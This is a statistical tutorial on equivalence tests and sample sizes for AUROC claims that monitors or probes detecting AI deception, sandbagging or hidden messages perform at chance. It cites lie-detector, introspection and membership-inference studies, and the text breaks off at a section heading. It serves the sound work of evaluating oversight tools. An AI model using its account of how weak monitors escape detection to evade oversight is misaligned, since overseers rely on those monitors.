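# Sample sizes for AUROC equivalence tests when the target behaviour is rare

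## What a chance-level AUROC claim says and what would support it

People who test AI systems often need a detector for some unwanted behaviour in a model's outputs, such as deception, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) or hiding messages in ordinary text. The detector might be a monitor (a second model that reads each output) or a probe (a small classifier that reads the first model's internal activations). It gives every output a score. Outputs that have the behaviour are positives, and the rest are negatives. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the usual measure of how well the scores separate the two classes. It runs from 0 to 1, and a detector whose scores carry no information about the behaviour has an AUROC of 0.5, the chance level.

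Most evaluators hope for a high AUROC, but sometimes they want to show that a detector fails to separate the classes, for example that a monitor misses a certain kind of lie. They then report an AUROC near 0.5 and write that the detector is at chance.

Suppose evaluators test a monitor on 20 deceptive answers and 5,000 honest ones, measure an AUROC of 0.52, and report that it performs at chance. The 90% confidence interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.63. It is this wide despite the 5,020 scored outputs because precision depends mainly on the size of the rarer class, which here is only 20. The result is therefore compatible with a true AUROC of 0.63. A monitor that good would rank the deceptive answer above the honest one in 63% of random pairs, which most people would not call chance performance.

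### AUROC as a pairwise probability

The receiver operating characteristic curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of positives that the detector flags against the share of negatives that it flags by mistake. The area under that curve has a simpler meaning. Draw one positive and one negative at random. The AUROC is the probability that the positive has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

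AUROC = P(positive scores higher) + ½ · P(tie)

The AUROC estimate from m positives and n negatives is the number of positive–negative pairs in which the positive scores higher, plus half the number of tied pairs, all divided by mn. Cortes and Mohri, in *Confidence Intervals for the Area under the ROC Curve*, identify this quantity with the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney statistic, which compares two groups by rank.

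In a small example, three positives have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four negatives have scores of 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Each cell below holds 1 if the positive scores higher than the negative, ½ if they tie and 0 if the positive scores lower.

| | Negative 0.7 | Negative 0.6 | Negative 0.2 | Negative 0.1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Positive 0.6 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 2½ |
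| Positive 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The total is 8½ out of 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.71. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling all seven would not change it.

The monitor's AUROC is based on 100,000 pairs, and the deceptive answer scores higher in the equivalent of 52,000. These comparisons are far from independent, since each deceptive answer appears in 5,000 of them. The variance formula that Cortes and Mohri quote gives a standard error of about 0.065 when the scores of both classes follow the same distribution. The interval from 0.41 to 0.63 is 0.52 plus or minus 1.645 standard errors.

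### Why a non-significant difference is not evidence of chance

The evaluators might defend their claim with a significance test of the null hypothesis that the true AUROC equals 0.5. The estimate is 0.3 standard errors from 0.5, which gives a p-value of about 0.76, so the difference is not significant.

That result was likely from the start. The table gives the approximate probability of a non-significant result at the 5% level for monitors of different true quality. It assumes 5,000 negatives and a normal approximation, which is rough for five positives.

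| True AUROC | Non-significant with 20 positives | Non-significant with 5 positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.55 | 88% | 93% |
| 0.60 | 66% | 88% |
| 0.65 | 36% | 79% |
| 0.70 | 13% | 66% |

With five positives, a monitor with a true AUROC of 0.60 produces a non-significant result almost as often as one that scores at random. If a non-significant result were enough to claim chance-level performance, an evaluator could make that claim just by collecting very few positives.

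Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, make the same complaint about replication studies. A large cancer biology project repeated experiments behind 15 null results, and counted 11 as successfully replicated because both the original and the repeat were non-significant. Pawel and colleagues reanalysed the 15 with a test designed to show the absence of an effect. Even with a generous definition of "negligible", only 4 of the 15 passed and the other 11 were inconclusive.

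This mistake is common in psychology. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 articles and estimated that 76% to 85% of articles discussing a non-significant finding treat it as the absence of an effect. The same mistake occurs with ROC curves. *The case for balanced hypothesis tests and equal-tailed confidence intervals* (2021) reviews articles that used Venkatraman's test, which compares two whole curves, and counts seven (15.2%) that took a non-significant result as evidence of equivalence. Venkatraman drew the same inference in his worked example.

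*Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research*, a review of animal research, puts "X did not perform significantly above chance" and "X performed at chance levels" in different categories. Any non-significant test is enough for the first statement, but the second claims that there is no effect, which needs separate support.

Work on AI deception uses the phrase loosely too. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes four detectors as "near chance" on lies that models told without being instructed to, with AUROCs of 0.53, 0.54, 0.61 and 0.72. Without a stated margin, it is hard to know which AUROCs the phrase rules out. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, were more careful with a small sample. They asked whether models that deceive claim they can defend an answer more firmly than they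 believe it. For GPT-OSS-20B, one benchmark yielded only 27 responses flagged as deceptive and 109 unflagged ones. They judged such numbers too small for a reliable comparison and did not count the model as evidence for or against the pattern.

### The equivalence test

A finite sample cannot show that an AUROC is exactly 0.5, but it can show that the AUROC is close to 0.5. Evaluators define "close" by choosing an equivalence margin, δ, which is the largest distance from 0.5 that they will still call chance. They choose δ before they see the data, based on what the detector is for.

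*Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter, traces the idea of equivalence testing to a 1954 proposal by Hodges and Lehmann, and the method to drug research. A regulator deciding whether a generic drug acts like the original faces a problem similar to the evaluator's. Under the standard rule for generic drugs, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two drugs must fall between 0.80 and 1.25 (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*).

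For AUROC, the test reverses the usual burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the detector is *not* at chance:

- Null hypothesis: AUROC ≤ 0.5 − δ, or AUROC ≥ 0.5 + δ.
- Alternative: AUROC lies between 0.5 − δ and 0.5 + δ.

The null hypothesis has two parts, so the evaluator runs two one-sided tests, a procedure known as TOST. With Â for the estimated AUROC and SE for its standard error, they are:

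z(lower) = (Â − (0.5 − δ)) / SE

z(upper) = ((0.5 + δ) − Â) / SE

The equivalence test passes at the 5% level when both test statistics exceed 1.645, and the p-value to report is the larger of the two one-sided p-values. Equivalently, the test passes when the 90% confidence interval lies wholly between 0.5 − δ and 0.5 + δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error in one tail. The two risks do not add up to 10% because the true AUROC cannot lie beyond both limits at once.

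Suppose the monitor's evaluators had chosen δ = 0.05. The lower test gives z = 1.08 (p = 0.14) and the upper test gives z = 0.46 (p = 0.32), so neither test rules out its limit and the claim fails. It would also fail with δ = 0.10. The narrowest margin these data could support is about 0.13.

The test can go wrong in two ways. It can pass when the true AUROC lies outside the margin, leading evaluators to declare a working detector useless. The procedure limits the probability of this error to 5%, provided the standard error is right. The test can also fail when the detector is at chance. The probability of avoiding this second error is the test's power, and the procedure does not guarantee that it is high. With 20 positives and δ = 0.05, power is zero because the interval extends 0.106 to each side of the estimate and would not fit inside the margin even if the estimate were exactly 0.500.

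A failed equivalence test does not show that the detector works, either. In the textbook chapter's example, two groups of 15 people differ in average mood by 0.32 points on a rating scale, and the researchers regard differences below 0.5 as negligible. The 90% interval runs from −0.99 to 0.35. It contains zero, so the difference is not significant, and it extends past −0.5, so the test does not establish equivalence. The study is inconclusive. With 200 people per group and the same averages, the interval shrinks to between −0.50 and −0.14. Both tests then succeed (the equivalence test only just, at p = 0.048), so the researchers can conclude that a difference exists but is too small to matter.

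In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested whether open-weight language models can tell when their internal activations have been altered. He altered the activations on some runs, left other runs alone, and asked the model each time whether anything had changed. The model's answer is the detector, and the altered runs are the positives. Over 11,216 pairs of runs from two models, the AUROC was 0.5007. The sample was so large that even this difference from chance was statistically significant, so Ferrara calculated the smallest margin the data would support and found that the advantage over 0.5 was below 0.0015.

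That bound covers only sampling error. Ferrara had dropped the answers that could not be parsed. When he instead counted them as evidence of "no change", his other measure of separation, d′ (zero at chance), moved from +0.004 to −0.122. The bound of 0.0015 therefore depends on the scoring rule, and the general finding of no useful separation deserves more weight than the bound's exact value.

Statistical methods for this already exist. Wellek and Ziegler, in *Mann-Whitney test for equivalence of two continuous distributions of arbitrary shape*, document software for Wellek's 1996 test of whether P(X > Y) is close to ½, which is the same as testing whether AUROC is close to ½. Riesthuis, in *Ready to ROC?*, provides a tutorial and an R package for planning equivalence tests on ROC curves by simulation.

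### Why the claim must be two-sided

A chance-level claim requires testing the lower limit as well as the upper one, because a detector with an AUROC below 0.5 still separates the classes. It ranks them in the wrong order, which can be corrected by multiplying the scores by −1. Reversing the scores turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A (Dowd, Blette and colleagues, 2024, *An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis*), so an AUROC of 0.3 becomes 0.7. In the worked example above, reversal turns 8½ wins out of 12 into 3½, and the AUROC falls from 0.71 to 0.29.

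Inverted scores occur in practice. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, tested a score that adds noise to an image and measures how little a vision model's representation of it changes. The method assumes that real photographs are more stable than generated images. For images from the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, this barely held at a low noise level, with an AUROC of 0.534. At a high noise level the AUROC fell to 0.149, or 0.851 with the score reversed. Zhou and Wang checked for a sign error. They had used one formula for all images, and the raw measurements showed that the generated images were in fact more stable (an average similarity of 0.650, against 0.389 for photographs). A test that checked only whether the AUROC was below an upper limit would have classed this score as "no better than chance".

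Evaluators need to test only the upper limit if they are making the narrower claim that a monitor, used as its makers intended, catches no more than a guess would. They can then write "no better than chance in the intended direction", but not that the monitor's scores contain no information about the behaviour.

### What the claim leaves open

Even when a two-sided equivalence test passes, the result applies only to one fixed detector on a particular kind of held-out output, so it does not show that the outputs are indistinguishable.

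The extreme case is a detector that gives every output the same score. All pairs are ties and each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever the outputs contain. Such a detector passes the equivalence test even with only two positives. Resampling identical scores always returns 0.5, so a bootstrap interval (one computed by repeated resampling) has zero width and fits inside any margin. Ferrara warns that a zero-width interval of this kind reflects a lack of variation and should not be mistaken for a precise estimate of zero.

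His experiment contains a real example. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered that nothing had changed on all 94 altered runs and all 96 unaltered ones that he could score, which gives an AUROC of exactly 0.500. But its stated confidence averaged 0.62 on altered runs and 0.86 on unaltered ones, and separated the two with an AUROC of 0.647. A linear probe on the model's activations identified altered runs with 95.8% accuracy, so the activations contained information that the yes-or-no answers did not reflect.

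Evaluators should look at the spread of the scores and check that their set-up can detect a signal before they interpret an AUROC of 0.5. Ferrara did the second check by training a copy of the same model to report alterations. On cases it had not seen in training, the copy answered correctly in all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones.

Scores that vary can also give an AUROC of 0.5 while still distinguishing the two classes. Identical distributions always give 0.5, but Dowd and colleagues point out that different distributions can too. If half the deceptive answers score above every honest answer and the other half score below every honest answer, the AUROC is 0.5, yet a rule that flags both extremes catches every deceptive answer without a false alarm. Pooling sources can also hide differences between them. In Zhou and Wang's audit, a pooled AUROC of 0.692 combined results for seven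 image generators whose individual AUROCs ranged from 0.408 to 0.931. With a different mix of generators, the high and low values could have cancelled out.

Finally, the result is specific to the kind of positive in the test set. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, the lie detectors that scored 0.53 to 0.72 on uninstructed lies scored 0.90 to 1.00 on lies the model was prompted to tell.

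## Why the scarcer class sets the variance of AUROC

The AUROC of the monitor tested on 20 deceptive answers and 5,000 honest ones had a standard error of about 0.065 at chance level. Scoring a million more honest answers would have left the standard error at about 0.065, while scoring another 20 deceptive answers would have reduced it to 0.046. The effects differ because of how the pairwise comparisons overlap.

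### Comparisons that share an output

The AUROC estimate is an average of mn pairwise comparisons. If the 100,000 comparisons behind the monitor's AUROC were independent, the standard error at chance would be 0.0016. The actual standard error is about 40 times as large because many comparisons share an output. A deceptive answer with an unusually high score wins nearly all of its 5,000 comparisons at once.

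To find the variance of the average, take any one comparison and ask how strongly it varies together with each of the mn comparisons, itself included. Leave ties aside for now, so that each comparison is 1 if the positive scores higher and 0 if it does not, and write A for the true AUROC. The formula needs two probabilities:

- Pxxy is the probability that two random positives both outscore the same random negative.
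- Pxyy is the probability that one random positive outscores two random negatives.

There are then four cases:

- The comparison with itself has variance A(1 − A).
- Another m − 1 comparisons use the same negative and a different positive. The product of two such comparisons is 1 only if both positives win, so its average is Pxxy and the covariance is Pxxy − A².
- Another n − 1 comparisons use the same positive and a different negative. By the same reasoning, the covariance is Pxyy − A².
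- The remaining (m − 1)(n − 1) comparisons share no output with the first. If the outputs are independent, the covariance is zero. (Outputs generated from the same prompt usually break this assumption.)

Adding these up and dividing by the number of comparisons gives the formula that Cortes and Mohri quote:

Var(Â) = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Pxxy − A²) + (n − 1)(Pxyy − A²)] / (mn)

When positives and negatives have the same continuous score distribution, Pxxy is the probability that the negative is the lowest of three scores drawn from it, which is 1/3. Pxyy is the probability that the positive is the highest of three, also 1/3. Each covariance is therefore 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. For the monitor, the variance breaks down as follows.

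| Relation to a given comparison | Number of comparisons | Covariance | Contribution to the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The comparison itself | 1 | 1/4 | 0.0000025 |
| Same negative, different positive | 19 | 1/12 | 0.0000158 |
| Same positive, different negative | 4,999 | 1/12 | 0.0041658 |
| No shared output | 94,981 | 0 | 0 |

The total variance is 0.00418, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.065. Comparisons that share a deceptive answer account for 99.6% of the variance.

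### Placement values and the floor

The same result is easier to picture with placement values. A positive's placement value is the share of negatives it outscores, with a tie counting as half. In the worked example with three positives and four negatives, the positives won 4, 2½ and 2 of their four comparisons, so their placement values are 1, 0.625 and 0.5. Their mean is 0.71. The mean placement value always equals the AUROC, because averaging the comparisons positive by positive gives the same result as averaging them all at once.

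Scoring more negatives lets the evaluators measure each placement value more accurately. With 5,000 honest answers, they know quite precisely where each deceptive answer ranks among them. But they still have only 20 ranks to average. A different 20 deceptive answers would have had different ranks, and scoring more honest answers cannot reduce that source of error.

As n grows, each observed placement value approaches a true value V, the probability that this particular positive outscores a random negative. The AUROC estimate becomes the mean of m independent values of V, and its variance becomes Var(V)/m. A positive with placement value V outscores two independent negatives with probability V², so Pxyy is the average of V², and Var(V) = Pxyy − A². The variance of the AUROC estimate therefore falls towards a floor:

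Floor = (Pxyy − A²) / m

The general formula has the same limit, since its other terms go to zero as n grows. When the two classes have the same continuous score distribution, placement values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Their variance is 1/12, so the variance of AUROC cannot fall below 1/(12m).

### The variance at chance level

Putting 1/3 for both probabilities and 1/2 for A in the general formula gives the variance for identical continuous distributions:

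Var(Â) = (m + n + 1) / (12mn) = 1/(12m) + 1/(12n) + 1/(12mn)

The second form shows what each class contributes. A single comparison at chance has a variance of 1/4, which splits into three equal parts: 1/12 from the positive's score, 1/12 from the negative's score, and 1/12 from the particular combination of the two. Averaging over m positives divides the first part by m, averaging over n negatives divides the second by n, and the third quickly becomes negligible. The scarcer class therefore contributes the larger of the two remaining terms, 1/(12m) and 1/(12n). With 5,000 deceptive answers and only 50 honest ones, nearly all the variance would come from the honest answers.

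| Positives | Negatives | Outputs scored | Standard error | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 0.058 | ±0.095 |
| 50 | 200 | 250 | 0.046 | ±0.075 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 5,050 | 0.041 | ±0.067 |
| 50 | 500,000 | 500,050 | 0.041 | ±0.067 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.041 | ±0.067 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 5,500 | 0.0135 | ±0.022 |

With 50 positives, increasing the number of negatives from 50 to 5,000 reduces the standard error by 29%, and increasing it again to 500,000 reduces the standard error by a further 0.5%. A set of 100 positives and 100 negatives gives as precise an AUROC estimate as one with 50 positives and 500,000 negatives.

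Adding negatives reduces the standard error while they are few. Four negatives per positive bring it within about 12% of its floor, the value it would have with unlimited negatives, and ten per positive bring it within 5%. After that, only more positives help much, and halving the standard error takes four times as many. The number of positives an equivalence test needs follows from this floor and the chosen margin.

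An equivalence test must also cover detectors whose true AUROC is slightly off 0.5, for which the two probabilities are no longer exactly 1/3. Cortes and Mohri give the formulas Pxxy = A/(2 − A) and Pxyy = 2A²/(1 + A), which Hanley and McNeil derived for exponentially distributed scores. With 50 positives and 5,000 negatives, these give standard errors of 0.039 at a true AUROC of 0.45 and 0.042 at 0.55, against 0.041 at chance. Cortes and Mohri question the exponential assumption, since real scores may not follow it. But these standard errors are close enough to the chance-level value that the chance-level formula can be used for planning near 0.5.

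### Tied scores

The formula assumes continuous scores, which probes usually produce, but a language model asked to rate how deceptive an answer seems on a scale from 1 to 10 produces many ties. A tied comparison counts as ½, so ties reduce the variance.

Let N = m + n be the number of outputs and t the number that received a given score. The corrected variance at chance is:

Var(Â) = [N + 1 − Σ(t³ − t) / (N(N − 1))] / (12mn)

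The sum runs over the different scores. In large samples, the corrected variance is very nearly the uncorrected variance multiplied by 1 − Σp³, where p is the share of outputs with each score. The correction is larger when the judge gives a large share of outputs the same score. The table assumes 50 positives and 5,000 negatives.

| How the judge uses the scale | Σp³ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
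| All ten scores equally often | 0.01 | 0.041 |
| A score of 1 for 60% of outputs, the rest spread evenly | 0.22 | 0.036 |
| A score of 1 for 90% of outputs, the rest spread evenly | 0.73 | 0.021 |
| A score of 1 for 99% of outputs, the rest spread evenly | 0.97 | 0.007 |

A judge that uses the whole scale needs almost no correction, but the standard error becomes very small for a judge that gives nearly every output a 1. In the last row, a judge at chance would score an average of only 0.5 of the 50 positives above 1. Evaluators should be wary of the small standard error here, because the normal approximation behind the usual confidence interval does not hold with so few informative scores. This is a milder version of the problem with the constant detector.

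Heavy ties also pull the AUROC towards 0.5. Suppose a judge scores 10% of deceptive answers as 2 and every other answer as 1. Every answer it scores as 2 is deceptive, which could be very useful, but its AUROC is only 0.55.

Software that accepts ties may not make this correction. *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests*, a simulation study of medical tests, gives a version of the variance formula that includes terms for ties. When two positives tie with the same negative, the product of the two comparisons is ½ × ½ = ¼, but this version uses ⅓. At chance level, the extra amount exactly cancels the correction. For the judge that gives 90% of outputs a 1, this version gives a standard error of 0.041 instead of 0.021. The error is conservative for a chance-level claim, because an interval that is too wide makes the equivalence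 test harder to pass.

### When the two classes have different score distributions

The floor of 1/(12m) assumes that positives and negatives have identical score distributions. When the distributions differ, the variance can be larger or smaller, even at an AUROC of 0.5.

Cortes and Mohri give an upper limit for continuous scores with a given AUROC:

Var(Â) ≤ A(1 − A) / min(m, n) ≤ 1 / (4 · min(m, n))

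The limit follows from splitting up the variance of a single comparison. Let W, the counterpart of V, be the probability that a random positive outscores one particular negative. The variance of a comparison, A(1 − A), is the sum of Var(V), Var(W) and a non-negative remainder, so Var(V) + Var(W) cannot exceed A(1 − A). If positives are the scarcer class, the variance of AUROC is largest when Var(V) = A(1 − A), which gives A(1 − A)/m.

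At an AUROC of 0.5, the limit is 1/(4m), three times the floor for identical distributions. The earlier example, with half the positives above every negative and half below, reaches this limit. Each placement value is either 1 or 0, so the AUROC estimate is the share of positives in the upper group. Its variance equals that of the share of heads in m fair coin tosses, regardless of the number of negatives.

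In the opposite case, every positive scores near the median of the negatives. Each placement value is then close to 0.5, so their average is too, whichever positives the evaluator draws. The remaining error comes from the negatives, and the variance is about 1/(4n). This is an exception to the rule that the scarcer class limits precision, although few real detectors are likely to come close to it.

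All three cases below have a true AUROC of 0.5, with 50 positives and 5,000 negatives.

| Where the positives score | Variance of placement values | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Spread out exactly like the negatives | 0.083 | 0.041 |
| Half above all negatives, half below | 0.25 | 0.071 |
| All near the median of the negatives | 0 | 0.007 |

The scores carry no information about the behaviour only in the first case, where the distributions are identical. In the second, flagging both extremes works, and in the third, flagging a narrow middle band identifies every positive with few false alarms. A histogram of placement values shows both patterns, and it should look flat if the distributions are identical. With 50 positives and many negatives, the variance of the placement values should be about 0.083 if the distributions are identical, with a standard error of about 0.011. A variance near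 0.25 or near zero would be strong evidence that the scores separate the classes, even with an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

Since evaluators do not know the score distributions in advance, they should use 1/(12m) for planning and estimate the variance from the data for the test itself. The usual estimate, often called DeLong's, adds the sample variance of the positives' placement values, divided by m, to the sample variance of the negatives' values (the share of positives that outscore each negative), divided by n. In the worked example, the positives' values are 1, 0.625 and 0.5, with a variance of 0.068. The negatives' values are 1/3, 1/2, 1 and 1, with a variance of 0.118. The estimate is 0.068/3 + 0.118/4 = 0.052. The standard error is therefore 0.23, so the AUROC of 0.71 from these seven outputs is very imprecise.

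This estimate is slightly too large on average. For continuous scores at chance, the excess is 1/(12mn), which is 1/(m + n + 1) of the true variance. That fraction is an eighth with three positives and four negatives, but only 0.02% with 50 and 5,000. Brunner and Konietschke (2024), in *An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance*, derive an unbiased estimator that also uses placements, remains valid with ties and is never negative. They point out that a biased variance estimate makes simulations of a test's error rate hard to interpret, because the effect of the bias is hard to separate from any error in the normal approximation. For an evaluator with dozens of positives and thousands of negatives, the choice between the two estimators hardly matters.

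The upper limit is the cautious alternative, but it can be very loose. Cortes and Mohri compared it with standard errors computed from six machine-learning test sets. On the two sets with the most uneven classes, the limit was 1.6 and 2.7 times the computed value. On the other four, the computed value was slightly above the limit. A true standard error can't exceed the limit under the formula's assumptions, so those computed values are only rough.

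### Event counts and event rates in a simulation study

The derivation implies that a low base rate is not a problem by itself if the test set contains enough positives. *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (Minus, Coley and colleagues, 2025) tested this with medical data, examining whether AUROC is trustworthy for models that predict suicide attempts, which follow fewer than 1% of mental health visits.

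The simulations used records of about 3.1 million visits, one per patient, with 149 predictors such as diagnoses and past treatment. The event was self-harm within 90 days. Each simulated dataset contained visits sampled from these records and outcomes generated from fitted models, with an event rate of 0.46%, 0.92% or 1.84%. Datasets ranged from 5,000 to 1,000,000 visits, and so from 23 events to more than 18,000. There were 2,500 datasets for each combination of event rate and size, and three kinds of model were trained on each dataset: logistic regression, ridge regression (which shrinks the coefficients to limit overfitting) and random forests. Each model's cross-validated AUROC was then compared with its performance on 1.6 million separate visits.

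In *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events*, the number of events, which was the size of the smaller class, determined how well the AUROC estimates performed. Once a dataset had enough events, about 1,000 according to the journal abstract, neither its total size nor its event rate further affected the bias.

In an earlier run of the study, reported in the master's thesis *Evaluation of Prediction Performance Metrics in the Rare Event Setting*, Minus (2023) paired datasets that had the same number of events but different event rates. For example, 50,000 visits at a rate of 0.92% and 100,000 visits at 0.46% both yield 460 events. She found no systematic difference within these pairs in coverage, the share of 95% confidence intervals that contain the true value.

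The interval widths also followed the theory. With 100,000 visits, the average width was about 0.04 for 460 events, 0.03 for 919 and 0.02 for 1,837, so quadrupling the number of events halved the width. With only 46 events, ridge regression's AUROC estimates spanned about 0.25 across simulated datasets, and the middle half spanned about 0.05.

For ridge regression and random forests, bootstrap intervals covered the true AUROC about 90% to 95% of the time, except in the smallest and largest datasets. Coverage was lower with the fewest events (23, 46 and 92) and fell to about 80–85% in the datasets of a million visits. Minus attributed the drop in the largest datasets to error in her estimate of each model's true AUROC, which she had made on a separate million visits. That error was no longer small relative to intervals only 0.01 wide. Intervals from a large-sample variance formula did worse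 than the bootstrap when events were few. Their coverage was below 80% in the two smallest dataset sizes and caught up with the bootstrap's at about 184 events.

Evaluating a fixed detector does not necessarily require 1,000 events. Minus and colleagues trained their models on the same data that they used for cross-validation, so a shortage of events also made the models worse. Logistic regression was affected most because it had to fit 149 predictors, sometimes with only 23 events. With 23 events, its true AUROC averaged 0.53, compared with 0.86 when it had a million visits at the same event rate. A fixed detector does not get worse when positives are scarce, and its AUROC estimate is unbiased with any number of them, though imprecise with only 20. The study's finding that precision depends on the event count, not the event rate, still applies to a fixed detector.

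### Prevalence affects precision but not the expected value

This may seem to contradict the common statement that AUROC does not depend on prevalence. *A classification framework for exploiting sparse multi-variate temporal features*, a study of adverse drug reactions in medical records, gives the usual reason for choosing AUROC on unbalanced data: each axis of the ROC curve is a share of one class, so it does not depend on the size of the other class.

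The expected value of an AUROC estimate does not depend on the number of negatives. If a detector has a true AUROC of 0.60, its expected estimate is 0.60 with 50 negatives or 50,000, provided they are the same kind of output. In the large datasets in Minus and colleagues' study, ridge regression's true AUROC fell only from 0.85 to 0.83 as the event rate rose from 0.46% to 1.84%. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged visits that were followed by self-harm, rose from about 5% to 15% when the model flagged roughly the riskiest 5% of visits.

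The base rate affects the precision of an AUROC estimate when evaluators score a fixed number of ordinary outputs, because it determines how many positives they get. The table shows the standard error for 10,000 outputs at an AUROC of 0.5 (chance).

| Base rate | Positives | Negatives | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.010 |
| 1% | 100 | 9,900 | 0.029 |
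| 0.1% | 10 | 9,990 | 0.091 |

The base rate affects the standard error here only through the number of positives. Scoring 100,000 outputs at a base rate of 0.1% also yields 100 positives, and the standard error is again 0.029.

Rebalancing the test set does not make the AUROC estimate more precise. With 50 positives, discarding negatives until only 50 remain raises the standard error from 0.041 to 0.058. Copying each positive 100 times, so that both classes have 5,000 entries, leaves the AUROC unchanged, but the variance formula then gives a standard error of 0.006, about a seventh of the correct value, because it counts every copy as an independent positive.

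## How to choose the equivalence margin

The equivalence margin δ is the largest separation between the classes that would be harmless. It depends on how someone would use the detector's scores, not on the number of positives in the test set.

A margin chosen to fit the sample size can be too wide. With 20 deceptive answers, the evaluators cannot support a margin narrower than about 0.13. But if a monitor with an AUROC of 0.60 would be useful to its owner, a margin of 0.13 would class a useful monitor as chance-level. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes a convention in replication research that sets the margin at the effect the original study had a 33% chance of detecting, which depends on that study's sample size. The chapter accepts this as a starting point when the original researchers never said which effects would matter, but calls it arbitrary and warns that smaller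 effects may still be important.

### The smallest effect size of interest

"Smallest effect size of interest" is psychologists' term for the smallest effect that would matter in practice or in theory. For a single ROC curve, Riesthuis expresses it as an AUROC. If that AUROC is 0.60, the equivalence margin δ is 0.10, the difference from the chance value of 0.50.

Riesthuis recommends weighing costs against benefits to decide what AUROC is high enough, and gives two examples from eyewitness interviews. An interviewing technique that needs long and expensive training might have to reach an AUROC of 0.80 to be worth adopting. An instruction to witnesses to report only what they remember costs almost nothing, so 0.60 might be enough. Textbook labels, such as "acceptable" for an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.8, don't help with this decision because they don't take into account what the detector is for.

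The same reasoning works for a monitor. Suppose a company's model produces a million answers a month, of which 1,000 are deceptive, and its reviewers can read 10,000. If they pick answers at random, they will find about 10 deceptive ones. The company decides that a monitor is worth running only if reading its 10,000 highest-scored answers would turn up at least 25 deceptive ones. The monitor therefore needs a detection rate of at least 2.5% while flagging about 1% of honest answers, and the evaluators need to convert this requirement into an AUROC.

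### From AUROC to detection rates

The conversion requires an assumption about the score distributions. The usual one is that both classes have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation, and that the positives' mean is d standard deviations higher. The difference between a random positive's score and a random negative's then has mean d and standard deviation √2, so:

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

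Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. To flag 1% of negatives, the evaluators set the threshold 2.326 standard deviations above the negatives' mean. The share of positives above that threshold is Φ(d − 2.326).

| AUROC | Separation d | Positives caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Positives caught at a 10% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.52 | 0.07 | 1.2% | 11.3% |
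| 0.55 | 0.18 | 1.6% | 13.5% |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 2.5% | 17.8% |
| 0.65 | 0.54 | 3.7% | 23.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 5.7% | 29.5% |

The company's requirement corresponds to an AUROC of 0.60, so δ = 0.10 suits its purpose. With an AUROC of 0.55, reviewers using the monitor would find about 16 deceptive answers instead of 10. An AUROC of 0.40 gives the same rates as 0.60 once someone reverses the scores, so the lower limit can be the same distance below 0.5.

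Research on membership inference, which tries to determine whether a document was in a model's training data, provides a check on these figures. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and flipped a coin to choose which document in each pair to insert into the training data of OLMo 2 1B, a small language model. Detectors that used only the trained model had AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.57 on documents inserted once, and none caught more than 1.6% of them at a 1% false-positive rate. With about 4,800 documents in each class, several of these AUROCs were significantly above 0.5, but Banaei and colleagues call the margin over chance "statistically visible and operationally worthless".

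The normal model was less accurate for Banaei and colleagues' strongest comparison, which measured how much more likely each document was under the trained model than under a twin trained without the inserted documents. The AUROC was 0.767, for which the normal model predicts a detection rate of 9.8% at a 1% false-positive rate. The actual detection rate was 3.8%, because uninserted arXiv papers tended to score high and pushed up the shared threshold. When they set a separate threshold for each group of documents, the detection rate rose to 16.5%.

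The normal model fails more seriously when a detector identifies a few positives with certainty and does no better than chance on the rest. The judge that scored 10% of deceptive answers as 2 and everything else as 1 catches that 10% with no false positives, but the normal model predicts from its AUROC of 0.55 that it would catch only 1.6% at a 1% false-positive rate. In general, a detector that identifies a share q of the positives with certainty and performs at chance on the others has an AUROC of 0.5 + q/2. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) describe an attack that identifies 0.1% of a model's training examples with certainty and performs at chance on the others. They consider this a severe breach of privacy and put the attack's AUROC at about 0.51, but the formula gives 0.5005, which would pass almost any equivalence test.

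Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the detection rate at a very low false-positive rate, because AUROC also averages over false-positive rates that no attacker would accept. Later work has followed this advice. *LeakBoost* (2026) treats AUROC as a supplement to low-false-positive measures. In *ImpMIA* (2025), two attacks on an image classifier both had an AUROC of about 0.81, but one was much better at very low false-positive rates. When a few confident detections would matter, evaluators should set an upper limit on the detection rate at a low false-positive rate as well as a margin for AUROC.

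### How weak signals accumulate

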